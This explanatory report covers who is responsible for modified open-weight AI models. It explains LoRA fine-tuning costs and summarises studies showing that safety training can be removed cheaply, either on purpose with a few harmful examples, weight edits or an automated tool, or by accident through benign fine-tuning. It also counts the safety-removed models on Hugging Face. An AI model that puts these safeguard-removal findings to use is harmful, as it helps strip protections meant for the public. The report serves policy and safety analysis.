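# Who is responsible for modified open-weight AI models

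## What is a derivative model, and who handles it before it reaches a user?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that store what a model learned in training, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. A comparatively short program combines the weights with a user's request to produce an answer, so anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer has the whole working model. Makers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet through an app or a programming interface (API).

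An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People who download a model get the trained weights, often with little information about what went into training them.

Users still benefit considerably from open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that organisations can run an open-weight model privately, send no data back to its developer and adapt it to their own tasks. Some kinds of safety research also need access to the weights.

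Before releasing a model, most developers give it safety training, which is further training to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help acquiring chemical weapons. The model's weights produce these refusals, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. According to AISI, safety training is often easy to reverse. Developers may also supply separate filter programs that check requests and answers. A filter works only while someone runs it, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), switching one off is trivial for a user who has the model.

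### Four kinds of derivative

A derivative model starts from another model's weights. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, annotators counted a model as derived if its maker had trained existing weights further, compressed them or merged them with others. Borrowing only another model's architecture or code was not enough. The model that supplies the weights is the base model, and the organisation that trained and released it is the base developer. Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models, sorts derivatives into fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and compressed copies, according to its *Model Cards* guide.

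Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of new examples, such as medical questions with good answers or conversations in Welsh. This changes the model's own weights, and the person who did the training can publish a complete new set. An adapter has a similar effect but is a small separate file of added weights, which a user loads together with the unchanged base model. Most adapter authors use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the file small and the training cheap. The file doesn't work without the base model, but its author can publish it without passing on any of the base developer's weights.

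A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them in chosen proportions. *Model Merging* (2026) states that the models must all be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and its experiments used 27 models derived from Mistral-7B. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. Hugging Face suggests that uploaders offer quantized copies for people with limited computing power. The people who make these copies usually aren't trying to change how the model behaves.

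Derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counts 146 descendants of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. Only eighteen, five fine-tuned models and thirteen compressed copies, were made directly from IBM's model. The other 128 descend from it through somebody else's derivative. Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models of all kinds on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry.

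### From developer to user

A hypothetical example shows how many people can handle a model before it reaches a user. A company called Alder trains a language model, Heron, gives it safety training and publishes the weights on a host, a site that stores models and offers them for download. Heron keeps refusing to write violent scenes for Marta, a crime novelist, so she fine-tunes it on a few thousand pages of fiction and uploads the result, Heron-Noir, to the same host. Heron-Noir writes the scenes, but it also answers some requests unrelated to fiction that Heron would have refused. Marta has not checked for this. Jonas, who converts popular models to run on ordinary laptops, posts a compressed copy. A small firm builds a writing app on Jonas's copy, and one of its subscribers uses the app to write threats against a neighbour.

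| Role | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer (Alder) | Heron's training data and its own test results, but not what happens on other people's machines | Training, testing, documentation, licence, manner of release | The release, until it happens |
| Modifier (Marta) | Heron's weights, Alder's published documents, her own examples | The model's behaviour | Her own upload |
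| Redistributor (Jonas) | The files he converts and Marta's description of them | File size, format and description | His own upload |
| Host | Uploaded files, their descriptions, the accounts behind them | Site rules, file checks, the information on each model's page, access limits | Further downloads from its own site |
| Application builder (the firm) | Requests and answers that pass through the app | Filters, logs, the data and tools the model can reach | A subscriber's access, or the whole app |
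| User (the subscriber) | The answers | The requests | Their own use |

Alder has dealt with none of the others except the host. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe the resulting gap in knowledge in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. A downstream developer, their term for anyone who modifies another actor's model, may know too little about the original to find the risks a change has created. Marta, for example, does not know what Heron learned in training. The original developer is also unlikely to predict every change people will make, and nobody at Alder was thinking about crime novels. Williams and colleagues add that a modifier can raise risk by making a model more capable as well as by weakening its safety features, and can do either by accident.

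The host can see more of the chain than anyone else, but much of what it knows comes from the uploaders. On Hugging Face, uploaders themselves enter the base model's name and the licence on the model's page. If Jonas leaves the base model's name blank, a visitor to his page may see no connection to Marta or to Alder.

The firm is closest to the harm. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, stresses that the people who build a product decide what data and tools a model can reach, which of its actions need a person's approval, and what the system records. A model that drafts text for someone to read can do less damage than the same model with access to an email account, and neither Alder nor Marta decided whether to give it that access.

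In practice, these roles can overlap. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, mapped them after a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that one company may hold several roles at once, and that a host which also runs models for its visitors can monitor their use much as an application builder can. Some roles can also be absent. If the subscriber had downloaded Jonas's copy to a laptop, they would have used it without the firm, the filter or the log.

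The same analysis uses sexual images made without the subject's consent to show how the work is divided. Base developers can screen their training data, and both they and modifiers can build in content filters. Hosts can enforce rules against models tailored to produce such images. Application builders can add detection and a way for users to report abuse, and social media platforms can limit the spread of the images. Partnership on AI also warns that some responsibilities may go unmet because so many parties are involved.

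### What a company keeps when it keeps the weights

Suppose Alder had kept Heron closed and sold fine-tuning as a service. Marta would send in her pages of fiction, and Alder would train a private version on its own servers and let her send requests to it. She would never have the model file, so Jonas would have nothing to compress. Alder could read her examples before training and test the result. Partnership on AI notes that customers can sometimes fine-tune closed models in ways that get around their safety measures. Alder could at least act when it found out about such abuse.

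*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable systems, lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes customer checks and monitoring as shifting to distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy the model. However, each of these can watch only its own site or customers.

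Release is also permanent. Alder can delete Heron from the host, and the host can delete Heron-Noir, but either step only stops new downloads from that page. People who already have copies can keep them and upload them again. If Alder finds a dangerous flaw in Heron, it can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to switch to it, and Heron-Noir will still be based on the weights Marta started from. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw the one copy that customers use.

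People who disagree about open release agree that no one can recall a model's weights afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states this without qualification, and Buytaert, who firmly favours open weights, calls the irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. Irreversibility is also part of the appeal of open weights, because a hospital or newspaper that builds on an open-weight model knows that the developer cannot alter it or take it away.

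Before publishing a model's weights in full, a developer can give access to vetted researchers only, or widen access in stages and watch how people use the model at each one, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets out. After full publication, the developer can no longer do either.

### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

How much permanence matters depends on what the models can do, and the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by looking back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Closed developers may have reached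 the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag could be larger.

Other measurements fall in the same range. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap looks somewhat wider for hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months as of October. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

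The leading models need far more computing power than a household has. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards took no more than a year to match the best performance of any model.

### Four senses of responsibility

Buytaert proposes that responsibility should follow control, with developers answering for training and release, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. But "responsibility" can mean at least four things in law and contract, and in the Heron case a different person could be responsible in each sense.

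A regulatory duty is something a public authority requires of a person or company whether or not harm has occurred. The EU's AI Act places such duties on "providers", who develop a model or system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for certain users, with exceptions for some open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models, must also evaluate them and protect them against cyberattack. A modified model may count as a new model under the Act, which could make Marta a provider too. However, Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to fall within these rules.

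Civil liability is the obligation to compensate someone for harm. The neighbour might sue the subscriber, the firm, Marta or Alder, and a court would broadly ask whether the defendant had been careless or had supplied a defective product, and whether that had caused the injury. It is uncertain how this body of law (tort law, in English-speaking countries) treats people who modify models, so Williams and colleagues list clarifying it as one option for governments.

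A criminal offence is conduct that the state punishes, and guilt usually depends on what a person knew or intended. Partnership on AI makes a related distinction for policymakers between misuse, which is intentional, and recklessness, which comes from misguided or uninformed action. The subscriber's threats count as misuse, while Marta's failure to test Heron-Noir looks more like recklessness. Some offences concern the model itself. For example, the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as it stood in early 2025, would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

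A licence term is a condition a developer sets for using its model. Licences for leading open-weight models often restrict use by the size of a company's user base, by age or by location, and a developer can also forbid harmful uses. Partnership on AI recommends forbidding them but concedes that enforcement may be difficult. If Alder's licence forbids harassment and the subscriber breaks that term, any claim for the breach belongs to Alder, and the neighbour would normally have to rely on civil or criminal law.

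## Why does changing an open model cost so little?

Marta could make Heron-Noir for a few dollars because Alder had already paid for the training that gave the model almost all its abilities. Alder trained Heron on trillions of words, while Marta adjusts it with a few thousand pages. She also uses LoRA, which avoids most of the extra memory that training a large model normally takes.

### How LoRA works

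A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Most of the model's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list into another. For example, a matrix W that turns a list of 8,192 numbers into another list of the same length has one weight for each pairing of an input with an output. W therefore has 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or about 67.1 million, and full fine-tuning can change all of them.

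Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W as it was and trained two thin matrices beside it, A and B. A condenses the 8,192 inputs to a much shorter list of, say, 16 numbers. B expands those 16 numbers back to 8,192, and the model adds the result to W's own output. With x as the input and h as the output:

h = Wx + BAx

The product BA has the same shape as W, so training in effect adds a correction to each of W's 67.1 million weights. But A (16 × 8,192) and B (8,192 × 16) together have only 262,144 weights, or 0.39% as many as W. The 16 is the adapter's rank. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, a rank-r adapter for a matrix with m inputs and n outputs has r(m + n) weights, while the matrix has m × n. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

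A few numbers can alter many model weights because the correction is built like a multiplication table. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67.1 million entries, but the two lists of 8,192 numbers along its edges are enough to rebuild it. A rank-1 correction is one such table, and a rank-16 correction is the sum of sixteen.

Most possible changes to W are too irregular to fit this pattern. Hu and colleagues suspected that the changes people want from fine-tuning are simple enough to fit it, and their tests supported this. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, a rank of one or two was enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288. On a standard set of language tests, a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 91.3 when fine-tuned with an adapter of 4.7 million weights, and 91.1 when all its weights were fine-tuned.

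LoRA mainly saves memory. For every weight it adjusts, a typical training program also stores the latest suggested change and two running averages of past ones. With LoRA, it stores these only for the adapter. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as complete models.

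Marta can also add BA to W permanently and publish the sum as a complete set of weights. That version runs as fast as Heron, and its users don't need a separate adapter file.

### What a fine-tuning run costs

LoRA made training GPT-3 only about 25% faster, so it can't explain why the computing bill is so small. The amount of text matters far more, because training takes a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) roughly equal to 6 × parameters (weights) × tokens. About two of the six operations run the model, and the other four work out how to adjust it.

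Suppose Heron has 70 billion parameters and Alder trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Marta fine-tunes it on 5 million tokens, which is about 3.7 million words, or forty novels:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Alder's training used three million times as much compute as Marta's. This gap matters for laws whose duties begin at a set amount of compute. Marta's compute figure is an upper limit for one pass through the text, because LoRA skips some of the calculations for the weights it doesn't change.

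An H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so Marta needs one for 5,250 seconds, or about 1.5 hours. The implied rental price was $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, she pays $4.30. Alder's training would take 4.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $13 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

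Rental prices vary a lot. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also reported a median advertised rate of $3.53. At those two prices, Marta's bill would be between $4.00 and $5.15. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that prices for one-year contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. But even if prices rose tenfold, she would pay only $43.

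The calculation leaves out set-up time, failed attempts and the work of collecting examples. Heron's weights also take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the 80 gigabytes an H100 holds, so Marta would have to rent at least two H100s for a shorter time or train with a compressed copy.

Actual bills are still about this size. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used a paid LoRA service to make models safer, and lists costs of $4.51 for a run on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and $17.34 for one on Meta's Llama. The total bill for *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, was $88.60. This covered 109 hours on rented consumer graphics cards, including pilots and follow-up experiments.

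Training a trillion-parameter model on the same 5 million tokens would take at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 21 GPU-hours, and cost about $61. Holding the model in memory is harder. At two bytes per weight, it fills two terabytes, so Marta would need at least 25 H100s working together, though only for about an hour.

### Removing refusals on purpose

Researchers showed in 2023 that they could undo a model's safety training cheaply, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises the early results. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute. Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13-billion-parameter version, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to undo safety training.

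In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested both deliberate and accidental loss of safety in the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They wrote 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning. Starting values differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

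| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training, and Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. The fine-tuned models also complied with harmful requests quite unlike those in the fine-tuning examples.

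OpenAI checked customers' training data at the time, but its system flagged none of the hundred harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic content, and training on these raised the share of harmful answers to as much as 87% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% for Llama. They reported the results to OpenAI before publishing.

People can also weaken a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) includes weight edits among the methods used to make the Hugging Face derivatives it reviewed.

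### Losing refusals by accident

Alpaca and Dolly, in the last two rows of the table, are popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Neither was meant to affect safety, but training on either one weakened both models' refusals. The effect was smaller than with harmful examples, but a modifier like Marta would have no particular reason to look for it. Qi and colleagues imagine a school chatbot whose makers trust the base model's safety training and never check whether it still works.

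Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, found a similar effect on hateful language. They fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on the Dolly dataset, using LoRA and a single modest GPU in Google Colab, and gave each model 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse. The share of toxic answers rose from 0.6% to 6.0% for Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and from 4.1% to 7.3% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama-2-7B, which started with the highest rate, showed no credible change.

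The most thorough test so far covers newer and larger models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. All the training data was harmless, and each LoRA run used just 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

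The kind of training data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals by that margin in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, training on Dolly did so in 18, and training on a set of coding instructions did so in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank before this training. It gave instructions after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on the maths problems.

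However, a modifier can't rely on the type of data to keep a model safe. The same maths problems raised compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on them also substantially reduced safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose refusals had survived in Cao and colleagues' runs. Different training settings may explain the conflicting results, since Qi and colleagues had found that settings more aggressive than the official ones generally caused larger losses of safety. Even when Cao and colleagues repeated a run with only the random starting point changed, compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Marta would therefore have to test the particular model she intends to publish.

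Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. Among the versions whose refusals weakened, those trained with LoRA complied with 34% to 59%, and those that were fully fine-tuned complied with 54% to 84%. Larger size may offer some protection. After LoRA training on the three instruction datasets, Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 13% to 22% of harmful requests, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 complied with 23% to 34%. The leading open-weight models are many times larger than either, so these results are weak evidence of how fine-tuning would affect them.

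A company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers can add safeguards during training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca for $17.42 and on Dolly for $37.95. The open models in the study became less safe after fine-tuning, but GPT-4o-mini's answers became less harmful. OpenAI's log included a safety evaluation, and the study suggests that the company had built safeguards into the service.

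### Why skills cost more than refusals

One explanation for the accidental loss of safety is forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses forgetting to explain why Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became less safe after training on maths, code and film-review data. If this explanation is right, a fine-tuned model might no longer recognise a harmful request.

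Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. They trained each probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in an original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, though, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, and to 87% in the rest.

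So the models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it affected their responses less. A probe can show only that information is present, and the model may not use it the way the probe does. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that the models simply lost this information, and it fits Qi and colleagues' description of safety training as shallow.

Changing an open model costs little partly because a model that refuses a request may already have learned everything it needs to answer. The modifier then only has to change whether it answers. Heron could write violent scenes before Marta downloaded it, because Alder had trained it on a lot of fiction. The change also comes quickly. In the runs that Cao and colleagues checked at intervals, about two-fifths of the eventual rise in harmful compliance had happened an eighth of the way through training.

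Teaching a model something new takes more data. If Heron had seen hardly any Welsh, Marta would need enough Welsh text to cover the vocabulary and grammar, and her forty novels' worth might not be enough. She might also need a larger adapter, since Hu and colleagues say hard tasks inevitably require more trainable weights. For specialised subjects, examples can be hard to get because someone with the relevant expertise has to find or write them.

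Some gains in capability are cheap, though. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on improving models significantly without expensive retraining, and other studies in which researchers taught models to use software tools or a web browser. In such cases, whoever modifies the model gives it a better way to use what it has already learned, or access to information stored elsewhere.

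Removing refusals doesn't supply missing knowledge either. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines "uplift" as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. A confident but wrong answer provides no uplift. Cao and colleagues measured compliance from answers of at most 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and Qi and colleagues scored answers on whether they broke the developers' usage policies. Neither study tested whether the instructions would work, so a compliance rate of 80% is weak evidence of how much a model would help a criminal.

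Deliberately removing a model's safeguards can also have uneven results. Hawkins and colleagues tested a popular derivative of Llama-2-7B whose safeguards had been removed, and it gave toxic answers to 10% of their prompts, up from 6.3% for the original. A derivative of Gemma-2-2B made with the same aim reached only 0.8%, up from 0.6%. Qi and colleagues found that training longer on harmless data did not necessarily make answers more harmful. They thought the extra training had probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

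Once a model's safeguards are removed, its usefulness to someone planning harm therefore depends mostly on what the base developer taught it. Qi and colleagues suggest choosing the original training data more strictly for this reason, although they expect that a model could still learn some harmful behaviour by generalising from harmless material. The ability to remove safeguards cheaply also becomes a more serious problem as base models improve.

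## How many models have had their safety training removed, and who spreads them?

More than a thousand Hugging Face accounts have published models whose safety training they deliberately removed. Their makers usually call these models "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 originals, whose makers removed the refusals themselves, and 8,164 compressed copies. If Marta had removed Heron's refusals on purpose, Heron-Noir would be an original and Jonas's version would be a copy.

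### Why the counts differ

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. Besides the originals and copies, it kept 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 models with their safety training removed as of July 2025. They trained a classifier on 2,436 models whose descriptions made their status clear, then used it to classify the rest, partly by the models and datasets they were built from, so a model with an uninformative page could still count if its maker had trained it on a collection of harmful answers.

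However, Lin and colleagues looked for any model without safeguards, whether or not someone had removed them. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases from the French company Mistral or the research group EleutherAI. Mistral-7B-v0.1, which leads the list with almost 20 million downloads, never had any moderation mechanisms. The seven releases account for about 40% of all downloads in the study, so its download totals are a poor measure of how popular safety-removed models are.

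*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 language models as of 9 September 2025 by searching names, tags and descriptions for eighteen terms. Most of the terms suggest missing safeguards, but they include "roleplay" and "unlock", and a role-playing model may still refuse harmful requests.

The most recent figure is lower. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags signalling missing safeguards. He did not explain how the models were counted. A count of tags would miss models whose makers mention the removal of safeguards only in the name or description. Some models had also disappeared from the site by then, including all those from one of the largest copying accounts. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that the supply has shrunk.

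| Source | Date | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Language models matching any of eighteen search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Safety-removed originals, compressed copies and merges | 12,182 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with certain tags | Over 6,500 |

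Compressed copies make up most of the two largest totals. Lin and colleagues identified 8,647 of them, and 10a Labs identified 8,164. Without these copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951 and 10a Labs' to 4,018.

All these studies count repositories, which are separate Hugging Face pages with their own files. Suppose Marta uploads Heron-Noir, Jonas uploads a compressed copy and somebody else uploads two more in different formats. The studies would count four models, although only Marta changed how Heron behaves. But they would miss a model whose safety training was removed if it had an innocuous name and an empty description. 10a Labs also left out private repositories and rival hosts such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

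### Whether the labels are right

10a Labs did not run the models it counted. GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody compared the results with human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. Results from Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of how hard the task is. On their labelled models, keyword matching was right 74% of the time, a Llama model that read the same information 85%, and their own classifier, which also used ancestry, 99%. These results show that descriptions alone can mislead, although GPT-5 is more capable than that Llama model and may have done better.

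Direct tests suggest that most of the labels are broadly correct. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to 84 models that their classifier had labelled as lacking safeguards. These models answered 69% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, while 22 safety-trained models answered 23%.

Sokhansanj tested twenty modified models and five unmodified ones on fifty requests. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The figures in the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a month earlier, were 74.1% and 18.8%. 10a Labs still cites the preprint's result.

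The 80% figure comes from twenty models that Sokhansanj chose to cover the main model families, favouring large, recent releases, so it doesn't describe all 8,608. All twenty had about 14 billion parameters or more, while the most common size in his collection was 8 billion. Some of the requests were unsafe only under Chinese regulation, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. The increase in compliance was also large for plainly criminal requests. Unmodified models refused practically all requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, while modified models complied with more than 75%.

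### Small share, millions of downloads

Models with their safety training removed are a tiny fraction of those on Hugging Face. The site had more than 2 million models in September 2025, according to Sokhansanj, and more than 3 million by late 2026. 10a Labs' 12,182 models would be 0.6% of the earlier total and 0.4% of the later one. The share among language models must be higher, because the totals also include models for images, speech and other tasks.

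The models in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding 837 models for which he had no figures. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. Individual safety-removed models can still be popular. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included a safety-removed language model with 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for the official model it is named after.

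Nobody can work out the number of users from these figures. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and a program on a rented server may download the same model each time the server starts. A single download can serve thousands of people through an app, or nobody if the person who downloaded it never opens the file. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, noted that developers cannot monitor use on other people's computers.

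About 92% of the models in Lin and colleagues' collection had no more than 10,000 downloads each. Counting repositories gives each of these the same weight as a model with a million downloads.

### Faster production since late 2025

Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in the summer of 2025, and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable base models. Production of modified models rose sharply after a tool that automated the removal of refusals appeared in November. Until then, according to 10a Labs, removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals. The tool made it possible with very little expertise.

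Accounts on Hugging Face published an average of about 89 safety-removed originals a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had ever published one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool cannot explain all of this growth. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month made with other methods or with no stated method, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of the difference may arise because the earlier figure is an average over 22 months, which hides any growth during that time. The tool's share could also be higher than 54%, because a fifth of all originals had no stated method.

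The tool's users were also more likely to publish more than one safety-removed model. Just under half had published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

Modifiers have also shifted toward Chinese base models, which were the starting point for 1% of new safety-removed repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, since Alibaba's Qwen models have become some of the most widely used open-weight models. About 41% of the safety-removed repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a good laptop or a consumer graphics card.

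### Many producers, few copiers

The people who remove refusals from models are mostly not the people who spread the results. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had produced original modified models and 1,011 that had published compressed copies. Only 24% of the producers had done both.

Production of safety-removed models is spread across many accounts. About 61% of producers had published only one model, and the 22 most active accounts had produced 31% of the originals. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of copies. The largest had published 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total. The owner of one of the other two claims to belong to the same team, so that team may be responsible for 40% of all copies.

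This difference follows from the work involved. A producer chooses a base model, decides what to change and may lose interest once the result is good enough. Someone who wants a model for writing stories, for example, has little reason to make fifty. Lin and colleagues used makers' tags and descriptions to identify what the models were for. About 44% were for uncensored content in general and 30% for sexual role-play, while fewer than 4% were for offensive cybersecurity.

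Conversion is nearly the same for every model, so a copier can automate it for thousands of them. The largest copying account runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, where people can ask for a particular model in a format that suits their computer. Copiers take whatever is public, and 10a Labs found no sign that they coordinate with producers.

Some copiers may hardly notice which of their models have lost their refusals. One of the three largest accounts has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 364 of its copies appear in 10a Labs' count. Another, with 936 copies, picked out models whose names or descriptions advertised missing safeguards. Jonas's uploads would look much the same whichever kind of copier he was.

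Sokhansanj found that twenty of 1,303 accounts received 86% of all downloads, and he suggests that people go to accounts with an established reputation. The account that tops 10a Labs' list of copiers had 9.2 million downloads in his data, more than a fifth of the total.

How much use depends on compressed copies is less clear. Sokhansanj also reports that they made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would be about 4.3 million. That total is hard to reconcile with the 9.2 million downloads for a single account that specialises in them. He inferred compression from names and tags, so the 10.1% may be too low.

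### How copies outlive the original

If Marta deletes Heron-Noir, Jonas's compressed copy stays online, and people who find it may never learn that the original was deleted. The copy also behaves much like the original. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models without safeguards answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, but the number varied widely between producers. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. For everyone else, the average was about 1.9. Some originals probably had no copies, so deleting one of those could remove it from public view.

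Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models in their study on other hosting platforms. One important platform is Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own online library. Users can install a model from the library with one command, without visiting Hugging Face.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce a model's availability. It infers this from the number of copies, since the study did not follow particular models after their removal. 10a Labs also says that models from the account with 936 copies, which disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection, persist elsewhere, but it does not say how many. Removing that account also took 936 repositories off the site at once, far more than removing a typical producer would have.

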